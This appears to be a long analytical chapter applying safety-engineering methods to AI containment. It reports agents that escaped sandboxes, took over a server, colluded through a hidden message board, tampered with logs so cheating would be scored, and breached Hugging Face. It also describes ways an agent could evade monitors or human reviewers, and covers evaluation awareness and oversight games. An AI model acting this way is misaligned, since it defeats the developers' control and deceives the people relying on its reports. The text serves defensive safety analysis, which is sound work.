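The rows on alerts are the most instructive. On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server provided for software downloads. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and closed the route the agents had used. They let the evaluations resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the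 internet on 8 July.

Closing one route left the agents searching for the next, because they still had the same tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out. The same repair would have been sensible for a leaking pipe, which doesn't look for a way around a patch. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that another internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

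Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's third alert came on 19 July, and on 20 July the company realised that the attackers were probably its own agents.

A barrier analysis takes the hazard as given, so it doesn't cover why the agents tried so hard to get past the barriers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, would reduce the number of attempts on every barrier. ISO/IEC rank design changes like these above guards because they leave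 less for the guards to stop.

The investigators also depended on records that the agents had some power over, a problem that doesn't arise when investigating a boiler explosion. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel, and that some tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring system would accept their cheating.

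The independent review was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period contains the attack but none of the three alerts, so the public account of how OpenAI handled the alerts comes from OpenAI. The company has been fairly candid about its mistakes, but an outside investigator would want to know why the evaluation continued after 27 June, when stopping it would have done the most good. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller investigation should cover, among other things, which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes.

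### Wrong settings and unknown flaws

A misconfiguration is a difference between how people set a system up and how they meant to. Safety engineers can catch one by comparing the settings with an approved list, having a second person check each change, and testing the barrier again afterwards. An unknown flaw is harder to catch because the software itself can contain an undiscovered weakness even when every setting matches the approved list, so someone has to search the software for it.

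Anthropic's case, as Anadolu Agency reports it, involved misconfiguration. In the July incident, the agents mainly used unknown flaws that they found by searching, in OpenAI's internal server and in Hugging Face's systems. Ordinary carelessness also helped them. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, which they used to set up their message board without breaking into anything. Hugging Face users had left working credentials on the public internet. On 19 July, agents extended their access inside OpenAI through a publicly known flaw that updating the software promptly might have closed.

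The September incident belongs in between. Somebody had set DNS up wrongly, and a thorough audit could have found the error, but the model found it first. A searching system makes old-fashioned mistakes like this one more dangerous, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a sandbox has 200 settings, any one of which opens a way out if it is wrong, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. A random fault that tests one setting gets through 0.1 per cent of the time. An agent that tries all 200 gets through if even one is wrong, and the chance of that is

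*1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent*

The sandbox is the same in both cases, but it is about 180 times more likely to fail against the agent. An engineer who estimated its probability of failure on demand from random faults would therefore underestimate the risk from the agent. Ordinary checks are still worth having. If they cut the error rate for each setting to 0.01 per cent, the same formula gives the agent about a 2 per cent chance of finding a way out.

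Checks of this kind do nothing about unknown flaws, so OpenAI used its own models to look for them. After the September incident, it had teams of agents attack its research environments. It had already cut the number of outside connections, keeping some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". The agents also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to hold them, and a hidden way for isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI says it fixed what they found and passed the details on to the software's makers.

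OpenAI's overall verdict was more reassuring. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, the company says that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This claim covers the sandbox and the monitors together, so the sandbox may still have routes that an agent could use if the monitors were off or missed something.

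The exercise is still a good idea, and probably the best available answer to unknown flaws. But it can reveal only the flaws that those agents could find with the computing power they had. A stronger model might find more, and each software update can introduce new ones. OpenAI has said it is reserving computing power to continue the attacks, which is the right response to flaws introduced by updates.

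### OpenAI's layers of protection

By November 2026 OpenAI was describing its protections as four layers, listed in *Managing frontier AI risk* as alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access, a rule it announced that October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models practise browsing on an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web.

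The offline world is an improvement on July's arrangement, in which the agents had no internet access but could use a server that did. If a model can do its training tasks with stored pages, engineers can remove connections they would otherwise have to guard. OpenAI has also changed its network so that a single compromised workload cannot open a path to the internet, according to SecurityWeek. This resembles the rule that a civil aircraft must survive any single fault.

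However, the offline environment already existed on 20 September, and the model got out of it. A rule against internet access works only through the settings and software that enforce it, and those can be wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also notes that OpenAI will keep the rule until better safeguards justify wider access, without saying what those safeguards would have to achieve. In a hazard log, that would be an entry with no closure criteria. If competitors gain an advantage by training on the live internet, OpenAI will find it easier to relax the rule because it never wrote down the conditions for doing so.

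The rule covers training, but customers want agents that can work online. The software company's coding agent can reach a short list of outside servers, and the July incident shows why that list deserves more attention than it gets. OpenAI had permitted connections to an internal server so that agents could install software, and the agents used it both to exchange messages and to get out of the sandbox. Every server on the company's list is in effect part of the sandbox's boundary, yet the company's hazard log gives the list's owner as "nobody".

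Monitoring has changed the most since July. Diario TI describes a system that checks most activity lightly and suspicious activity more closely. Activation probes, small classifiers that read patterns inside the model as it works, flag anything worrying and are deliberately set to raise many false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it flags a problem, an investigating agent reviews the monitored agent's whole history. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

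The system also sends the second model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag. A capable model that learned what the probes miss could avoid them, but it could not predict which activity would be sampled. If a model makes 20 harmful moves that the probes all miss, and the system samples each one independently, the chance that at least one reaches the second model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. For a single harmful move the chance is 5 per cent, so sampling works much better against a long campaign like July's than against one quick act. The second model also has to recognise the harm.

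### How quickly the alarm rings

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which the company replayed recorded activity from July through its new monitors. Business Today reports that in this replay the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to step in.

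The replay is weak evidence about the next incident, though the claim may well be true. The figures are OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of them. OpenAI also built the new system after studying the July incident closely, and says it used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting the behaviour involved. The monitors may therefore do better on the replay than they would on an unfamiliar incident.

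The replay also cannot show how agents would react to the monitors. The monitors were not running in July, so the agents were not trying to get past them, and the recorded moves stay the same whatever the monitors do. A new system that knew about the monitors might keep its plans out of its written reasoning or move more slowly. The attacks by OpenAI's own agents during the pause after the September incident come closer to a fair test, because they checked whether an agent could get out unnoticed.

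The September incident provides some evidence from a real escape. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, a great improvement on July. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that someone had to shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused its frontier training for 11 days. The company's replay figure measures only the time to an alert, so it leaves out the delay between alert and shutdown, which was the longer part of the response in September.

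OpenAI responded with Control Room, a central system for stopping research models. Before producing any output, the software that runs a model checks whether its job still has permission. Once someone withdraws that permission, the output ends within 35 seconds, even if the job ignores an instruction to stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the system breaks down. Railway air brakes work the same way, stopping a train that loses air pressure.

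This is good engineering, and it deals directly with the automatic stop that failed in September. It does not shorten the time people take to decide, and the 35 seconds begin only after that. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often the company has used it. The article also says that the surrounding research process may keep running after the model stops producing output. A program that an agent had already started on someone else's server would presumably keep running too.

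The software company may have only minutes between a harmful merge and the nightly release, so holding the release would help more than a faster stop.

### Planning for an intelligent adversary

Banks, armies and nuclear plants have long had to protect things from people who look for gaps in their defenses, and nuclear security has a formal method for it. The method starts from a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. It covers how many there are, what they know, what weapons and tools they carry, and whether an employee is helping them.

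The government or regulator writes the description, drawing on intelligence about real groups. The plant's operator then designs fences, alarms, locks and guard posts to defeat those attackers, and the regulator checks the result. In the United States, the description includes well-trained attackers in one or more teams, explosives, vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and inside help. The exact details are secret. Mock attackers test the defences at least once every three years.

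The central calculation compares two times. Once an alarm has detected the attackers, the remaining barriers must delay them for longer than the guards need to arrive:

*delay remaining after detection > time to respond*

Suppose an alarm on the outer fence detects attackers who need six minutes to cut through a steel door and four more to break through an inner wall. The guards arrive in eight minutes, before the attackers get through. If the only alarm is on the inner wall, the attackers need just four minutes after it sounds, and the guards arrive too late. Alarms belong as far out as possible, because a barrier that attackers cross before any alarm sounds gives the guards no extra time to respond.

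If the attackers have a better tool that cuts through the steel door in one minute, the total delay falls to five minutes and the same plant fails, though nothing about the plant has changed. The door's original six-minute delay depended on the attackers' tool as well as the door, so engineers cannot calculate the delay until someone has specified the most capable attacker they have to plan for. Without that upper bound, they could never make the door thick enough to finish the design.

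OpenAI's replay easily passes the nuclear test on paper, because the delay after the alert was 30 hours and a response should take a few hours at most. But the 30-hour figure applies to Hugging Face's defences against the models of July. AISI's Zero Energy test shows how quickly such a figure can go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, never broke into the simulated network, but two later models did so reliably. An engineer who had used GPT-5.6 Sol as the design basis threat would have wrongly declared the network secure.

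The calculation needs an upper bound on abilities, which is harder to set for an AI model than for a group of saboteurs. Intelligence agencies can study real groups, and people's limits change slowly. A developer learns about a model's abilities mainly from tests, which give only a lower bound. The developer can add a safety margin, but nobody has a good way to decide how large it should be, particularly if the model might underperform in tests on purpose.

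Some parts of the threat are easier to bound because the developer controls how many copies of a model run, for how long and with how much computing power. Such control would have mattered in July, since OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible were using very large amounts of reasoning. An attack plan for 1,200 agents that can talk to one another is very different from one for a single agent that must finish in an hour. The agent's skill also matters less against some delays. If a release must wait until morning, even clever code can't go out at 2:00, provided that the agent can't alter the release system.

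A defender of the method can also argue that nuclear planners do not know the true upper limit either. A large army could take any power station. The design basis threat is partly a decision about who is responsible for what, and American rules do not require a plant's operator to defend it against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. An AI developer could likewise declare the most capable model that its containment is built to hold. This would be useful because outsiders could dispute the limit and engineers could test against it. But if a model exceeded that limit, the developer would have no army to call. Its main remaining option would be to stop running the model, which would work only if the developer found out in time.

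## The human operator as a barrier

A person is usually responsible for noticing a problem in time and acting on it. Process plants have relied on people for this for decades, but their engineers count an operator as a barrier only under certain conditions. A company that asks a person to supervise a capable AI system may struggle to meet those conditions.

### What an operator needs

Suppose an alarm sounds at the fuel depot because a tank is nearly full. To prevent a spill, the operator needs a clear signal, the ability to diagnose the problem, and enough time and the means to close a valve before the petrol reaches the top. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) turns these needs into questions that a plant can check, including whether the operator is strong enough to turn the valve.

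Their rule on time is that the operator should be able to finish the response within half the interval between the alarm and the accident. They also want the operator to have more than five minutes if the work can be done from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. The plant has to write a guide to the response, train everyone who might be on shift, run drills and keep the results.

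Bridges and his co-authors give no credit to an operator whose own mistake started the trouble, because the tiredness or bad instructions that caused the mistake are probably still there. The software company could easily break this rule by counting an engineer's approval of a change as a barrier against bad wording in the task that the same engineer gave the coding agent.

Engineers usually assume that an operator who meets the conditions will fail one time in ten, a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the same figure as typical for a well-designed system and allows 0.01 at best, where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Bridges and colleagues accept 0.1 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, can respond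 alone and can see whether the response worked.

The figure is a convention, and some engineers doubt it. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The response can fail without any operator error if the instrument is faulty or someone has silenced the alarm.

### Estimating how often a reviewer fails

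Closing a valve when an alarm sounds is much simpler than reviewing code. Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at different kinds of task, and one of its most widely used methods is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1985. The analyst chooses the closest of nine general task types, each with a basic failure probability, and then adjusts it for "error-producing conditions" such as time pressure. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies:

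*failure probability = basic probability × [(maximum − 1) × proportion + 1] × …*

with one bracket for each condition.

Suppose an engineer at the software company has to approve the agent's change to the payments code on a busy afternoon. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, an oil and gas industry briefing, gives a basic error probability of 0.16 for a complex task requiring high comprehension and skill. The multipliers below come from Bell and Williams's *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), and the proportions are invented.

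| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.1 | (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.0 |
| Distraction | 4 | 0.2 | (4 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6 |

The result is 0.16 × 2.0 × 1.6, or about 0.51, so the engineer would miss a harmful change about half the time. Removing both conditions lowers the probability to 0.16, which is still worse than the standard 0.1.

Suppose the agent has used a technique that the engineer has never seen. Unfamiliarity has a maximum multiplier of 17, and applying only a tenth of that effect multiplies the result by another 2.6. That gives 1.33, which the analyst would cap at 1 because a probability can't be higher. On these assumptions, the company should give the approval no credit.

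A second analyst might halve the proportions for time pressure and distraction, and would then get 0.31 instead of 0.51. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* warns that HEART needs expert application and is subject to user error. The formula also treats the conditions as independent, though a hurried engineer is often distracted too.

The multipliers have somewhat better support. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources, found 180 papers with usable error data, and upheld 32 of the original 38 conditions. But in some cases they upheld a condition only because they found no new evidence against it. Williams had also invented the method under review.

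HEART is more useful for comparing improvements than for deciding whether a reviewer is good enough. In the example, removing the time pressure halves the failure rate, while removing the distraction cuts it by three eighths, so the company should remove the time pressure first if the two changes cost about the same.

The method also takes the difficulty of the task as given, but an agent that wanted a harmful change approved could make the review harder by splitting the change into ten parts that each look harmless. It could also submit the change at three in the morning, about when Bell and Williams put human reliability at its lowest.

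### What a capability gap takes away

A fast system leaves its operator too little time to intervene. The software company discussed earlier has this problem when a suspension comes after the nightly release. If an alert takes 30 minutes to reach the engineer on call and the agent's merges are spread evenly over the day, only about 2 per cent of them fall in the last half hour before the release, when the alert would arrive too late. An agent that knew the schedule could put all its harmful merges in that half hour. The engineer would then never stop them in time, even though the average time available across all merges would still look long.

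An AI's superior expertise makes diagnosis harder for the operator. According to Bridges and colleagues, a good troubleshooting guide takes the operator through deciding whether the alarm is real, finding the cause and fixing it. Its writer has to know the likely causes, so a company can't write one for an attack that nobody there understands.

The company can solve part of this problem by fixing the response in advance. HSE cites industry guidance that the written response to a safety alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant". "Hold tonight's release if there is any alert" meets that standard, unlike "investigate anything odd", and the engineer can follow it without understanding the alert. However, every false alarm then delays a release. Bridges and colleagues value human operators largely because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, and a fixed rule gives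 up that benefit. The trade seems good for a nightly software release, where a day's delay usually does little harm.

A persuasive explanation makes a warning sign easier to dismiss. A tank alarm comes with no argument for ignoring it, but a coding agent may submit an odd-looking line with a fluent account of why it is necessary. Carlucci and colleagues worried that reviewers who read the explanation first would only check the code against it. The company could have reviewers read the code and write down their concerns before they see the agent's explanation.

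An operator with all of this still needs a working suspension control. If the agent can change its own permissions or interfere with its suspension, even a prompt and correct decision to suspend it may have no effect. The company should therefore run the control on a system that the agent can't reach.

### How closely people check

People tend to accept a machine's output with less checking than a colleague's, a habit known as automation bias. With AI agents it often takes the form of approval fatigue: a user who has clicked "approve" 200 times without incident stops reading the requests. Anthropic and Perplexity have both described this as a central weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

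Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents are more mixed. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be sensibly switching from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That would work well against ordinary mistakes but badly against a harmful change that looks normal.

The evidence on code review is no more conclusive. The survey that Kerner described measured engineers' confidence. Chen and Stratton measured how long reviews take, but a change may wait in a queue for ten days and then get two minutes of attention. Neither study gives a failure rate, so the company cannot use either to decide how much credit to give its reviewers.

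The company could measure the rate by planting harmful changes among the agent's ordinary ones, without warning the reviewers, and counting how many they approve. If the reviewers caught 29 out of 29, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten, because reviewers who missed one in ten would catch all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). To show with the same confidence that their miss rate is below 0.01, they would have to catch 299 out of 299. Like the company's test of its monitor, this test would cover only flaws that the engineers had thought of.

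### Using AI to supervise stronger AI

If people can't keep up, AI systems might help them. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let weaker supervisors, whether people or AI models, oversee stronger systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well this works as the capability gap between supervisor and system grows, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" reports experiments in which language models played four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the Guard. Each model got a separate Elo score for each role in each game. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should win about 91 per cent of the time. The paper measures a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two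 AI answers is better.

They then fitted lines showing how skill at each role rises with general ability, and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the Guard:

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify the one secret killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
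| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the best result, but a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. If these Guards were barriers, their probabilities of failure on demand would range from 0.48 to 0.91, compared with 0.1 for the operator at the fuel depot. The estimated probabilities rise as the capability gap widens.

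These figures assume that the supervisors use the best number of steps. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the system to be supervised is 400 points above the first Guard, both roles gain equally from general ability, and the Guard has a 600-point advantage when the players are equally able. The paper's formula then gives a single step a 76 per cent chance of success. Two steps of 200 points each have a 91 per cent chance, or 83 per cent together. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 80 per cent because there are more chances to fail. If the Houdini has the advantage when the players are equally able, extra steps don't help.

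Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the closest to the software company's problem. The Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one chosen input. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis did not do much better than 50 per cent against the weakest Guards. The 10 per cent estimate for the Guard therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested.

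That extension may be too pessimistic. Engels and colleagues found that more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding working ones. This advantage should disappear once every model can write a working backdoor, but the estimate assumes that the lines never level off. However, the game was also easier for the Guard than real code review would be, because the backdoors were often obvious to people, while a real attack might spread across several files.

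The other limits make it hard to say which way the estimates are wrong. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a model with aims of its own may behave differently. In Wargames the AI described its escape rather than carrying it out, and a third model decided whether it had succeeded. The players were models from the time of GPT-4o, far weaker than those of 2026, and no people took part. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any real system. The finding that the choice of task matters is more durable, since greater ability helped the supervisor more in three games and the attacker more in the fourth.

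AI safety researchers broadly accept that scalable oversight might not extend to superhuman systems. Nobody has verified that the supervising models are aligned, yet AI developers already use such models for a growing share of their internal safety work. Engineers then have to trust a supervising model that they may not understand either. Better oversight could also encourage developers to build systems that people could not supervise unaided, so success in this research would not necessarily make anyone safer.

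### Can the less capable stay in control?

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He points out that computer scientists normally ask whether a problem can be solved before they spend years on it, and that nobody has shown that this one can. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. He concedes that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations, but writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human existence is at stake, and expects partial control to be insufficient in most cases.

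Probably nobody can guarantee control of an AI system more capable than its operators, but safety engineers don't guarantee the safety of a fuel depot either. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is still terrible, but barriers that reduced the chance to that from 50 per cent would be well worth having.

A better argument for his conclusion is that small risks accumulate. Engels and colleagues give a formula for a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. Suppose a developer replaces its model four times a year and each replacement carries a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing control. The half-life is then 69 replacements, or about 17 years. If each replacement carries a 10 per cent chance, the half-life is about 20 months. Any constant risk eventually brings the chance of keeping control close to zero.

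But the risk need not be constant. If it started at 1 per cent and halved with each replacement, the total chance of ever losing control would be only about 2 per cent. Permanent control is therefore possible in principle without perfect safety, provided that supervision improves fast enough. The disagreement is about whether supervision can improve faster than the systems it supervises. Three replies to the uncontrollability argument give reasons to think that it might, or that it might not need to.

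Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. People who could never solve a sudoku can check a completed one in a minute. Some properties of code are also easy to check, such as whether a page loads in under a second. It is much harder to check that code never does anything harmful, because a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a backdoor needs only one of them. The agent could supply a mathematical proof that its code meets a specification, and a simple program could check the proof, but someone would still have to write a specification that left nothing important out. Results from Backdoor Code partly support the claim that checking is easier. Guards, which look for backdoors, had the advantage at low levels of ability, but Houdinis, which insert them, gained more as ability rose.

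Institutions also supervise experts who know more than they do. A hospital board can't judge a surgeon's technique, but it can count patient deaths, ask another surgeon for an opinion and withdraw the first surgeon's permission to operate. This works because bad results eventually show, the hospital survives them, and the second surgeon has no particular reason to cover for the first. The software company can also count its agent's bugs, but it can't wait for a catastrophe to show up in the statistics, and its second opinion comes from a copy of the same model. Debate is meant to provide a rival expert, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

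The most practical reply is that people may need to control only a few of a system's actions. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) write as specialists in requirements engineering, the work of specifying what a system must do. They think existing methods are probably good enough to specify limits on what a superintelligence can do, such as confining it to approved channels or shutting it down when a test detects dangerous activity. They think it is much harder to specify what it should want. The software company doesn't need to understand everything its agent thinks about if it can control what the agent merges, which servers it contacts and what permissions it has. Engineers already use simple monitors to keep complicated controllers within safe bounds.

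Specifying a limit is easier than enforcing it, however, as OpenAI found when a model got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline. Yampolskiy regards confinement and shut-off switches as temporary measures at best. Limiting a system's actions also protects only against harm that requires a forbidden action. A coding agent's main permitted action is to change software that people depend on, so it can cause harm without doing anything forbidden. The company could let the agent work only on the search page and keep it away from customer data. That would remove many of the worst outcomes without anyone having to outthink the agent, but the company's engineers would have to write the rest of the code themselves.

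## Test results and safety cases

Engineers at a software company might test a coding agent on thousands of tasks and find no harmful changes. Before the company decides how much to let the agent do, they still need to know how high the true failure rate could be and whether the agent would behave the same way in real work. A safety case sets out their answers as an argument, so that others can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

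### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every task carries the same unknown probability *p* of a harmful change, and the tasks are independent of one another. The chance that *n* tasks in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely, since a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one failure:

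*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an AI agent has merged 5,000 code changes without causing harm, the upper limit on its rate of harmful merges is about 0.06 per cent. At 100 merges a day, that rate would still mean a harmful merge about every 17 days.

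To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would require about 47,000 trials. If they retrain the agent to remove the fault, they have a different agent and, strictly speaking, should restart the count.

Some industries make much stronger claims. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, mention requirements for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour in some safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that figure, or some 340,000 years. One year without a failure supports a limit of only about 1 in 2,900 per hour.

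In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the best-known statement of the problem, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could justify claims of ultrahigh dependability. An engineer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then watches it run for a year without failing, should give it only an even chance of getting through another year. A much stronger claim needs other support, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof or long experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these could justify claims of ultrahigh dependability either.

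Safety engineers largely accept that statistical tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508-7 recognises this. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had nevertheless certified. Aviation regulators can certify software without full proof from tests because they also know how engineers designed, wrote and reviewed it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model works, so a claim about its safety depends more heavily on tests.

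AI developers have the advantage of being able to run many copies of a model at once. A million copies could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But the trials also have to be independent. If the engineers write 300 scenarios and run each 100 times, they get 30,000 results, yet a flaw that depends on the situation may appear in every run of one scenario and in none of the others. For such a flaw they have only 300 trials, and the upper limit they can put on its rate is 1 per cent.

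### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three also requires representative trials, meaning that the tasks resemble the agent's real work and the agent treats them the same way. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, undermines the second requirement. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass every trial and still do harm in its real work.

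In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being in a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one training run. The study also found evidence that this awareness changes behaviour, as models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test.

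The effect on the engineers' limit is easy to work out for a simple case. Let *r* be the share of tests that the agent recognises, and *f* the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. Suppose it always behaves well when it believes it is in a test, and otherwise does harm with probability *q*. Each test then fails with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, so *n* clean tests limit *q* to 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). In real work the agent does harm at a rate of (1 − *f*)*q*, which gives

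*harm rate in real work ≤ (3/n) × (1 − f)/(1 − r)*

If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, *f* is zero and only the unrecognised tests count. For 30,000 clean tests, the results are:

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2% | 29,400 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 20.6% | 23,820 | 1 in 7,940 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
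| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 100% | 0 | None |

At face value, a recognition rate of 20.6 per cent matters little, because the engineers could make up for it by running 26 per cent more tests. Under the formula, even a high rate is harmless if the agent is only guessing. An agent that suspects a test in 20 per cent of tests and in 20 per cent of real tasks cannot tell them apart, and the limit returns to 3/*n*. Developers who publish a figure for evaluation awareness should therefore also publish how often the agent suspects a test in real use.

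The simple case understates the risk if the agent recognises the tests that matter most. A test that offers an easy opportunity for harm, such as a password lying in an obvious place, tends to look staged. Suppose 1,000 of the 30,000 tests offer such an opportunity, and the agent recognises all of those and no others. Its recognition rate is only about 3 per cent, so the formula barely changes the limit. But the engineers have learned nothing about what the agent does with a password it believes is real.

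The measured rate may also be too low, because researchers who rely on a model's written reasoning miss any suspicion that it does not write down. In OpenAI's terms, a model that intends to cheat is more "monitorable" if it says so in its reasoning. Newer models seem to be less monitorable. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026 by three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a drop in monitorability in the company's Astra-class models. OpenAI has itself reported that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If a newer model mentions tests less often than the one in the 2025 study, it may be less aware of them, or it may write down less of what it has worked out.

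The software company can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from real bug reports and code. It can also treat the agent's everyday work as a long series of trials. These trials are realistic, but they offer few opportunities for serious harm. The engineers can only count the failures they notice, so they would record a merge with a well-hidden flaw as clean.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

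The basic unit of a safety case is a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent makes a harmful merge less than once in 10,000 merges". The argument explains why the evidence, which might be a set of test results, supports the claim. People tend to leave out the argument because the connection seems obvious. For example, someone who concludes that the agent is safe because it passed 30,000 tests has assumed that it behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

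Many industries draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each element has its own shape. Part of the diagram for the coding agent might contain these:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | Version 12 of the agent is acceptably safe to change the search page |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The agent runs in the sandbox, with the permissions listed in the hazard log |
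| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazardous event in the log |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The agent makes a harmful merge less than once in 10,000 merges |
| Solution | Circle | Results of 30,000 clean tests |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle with a diamond below it | The agent behaves in tests as it does at work |

Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, so Goal 2 depends on both the test results and Goal 3. A "solution" in GSN is only a reference to data, not a claim. The diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet, so a reviewer can see the gap in the argument within seconds.

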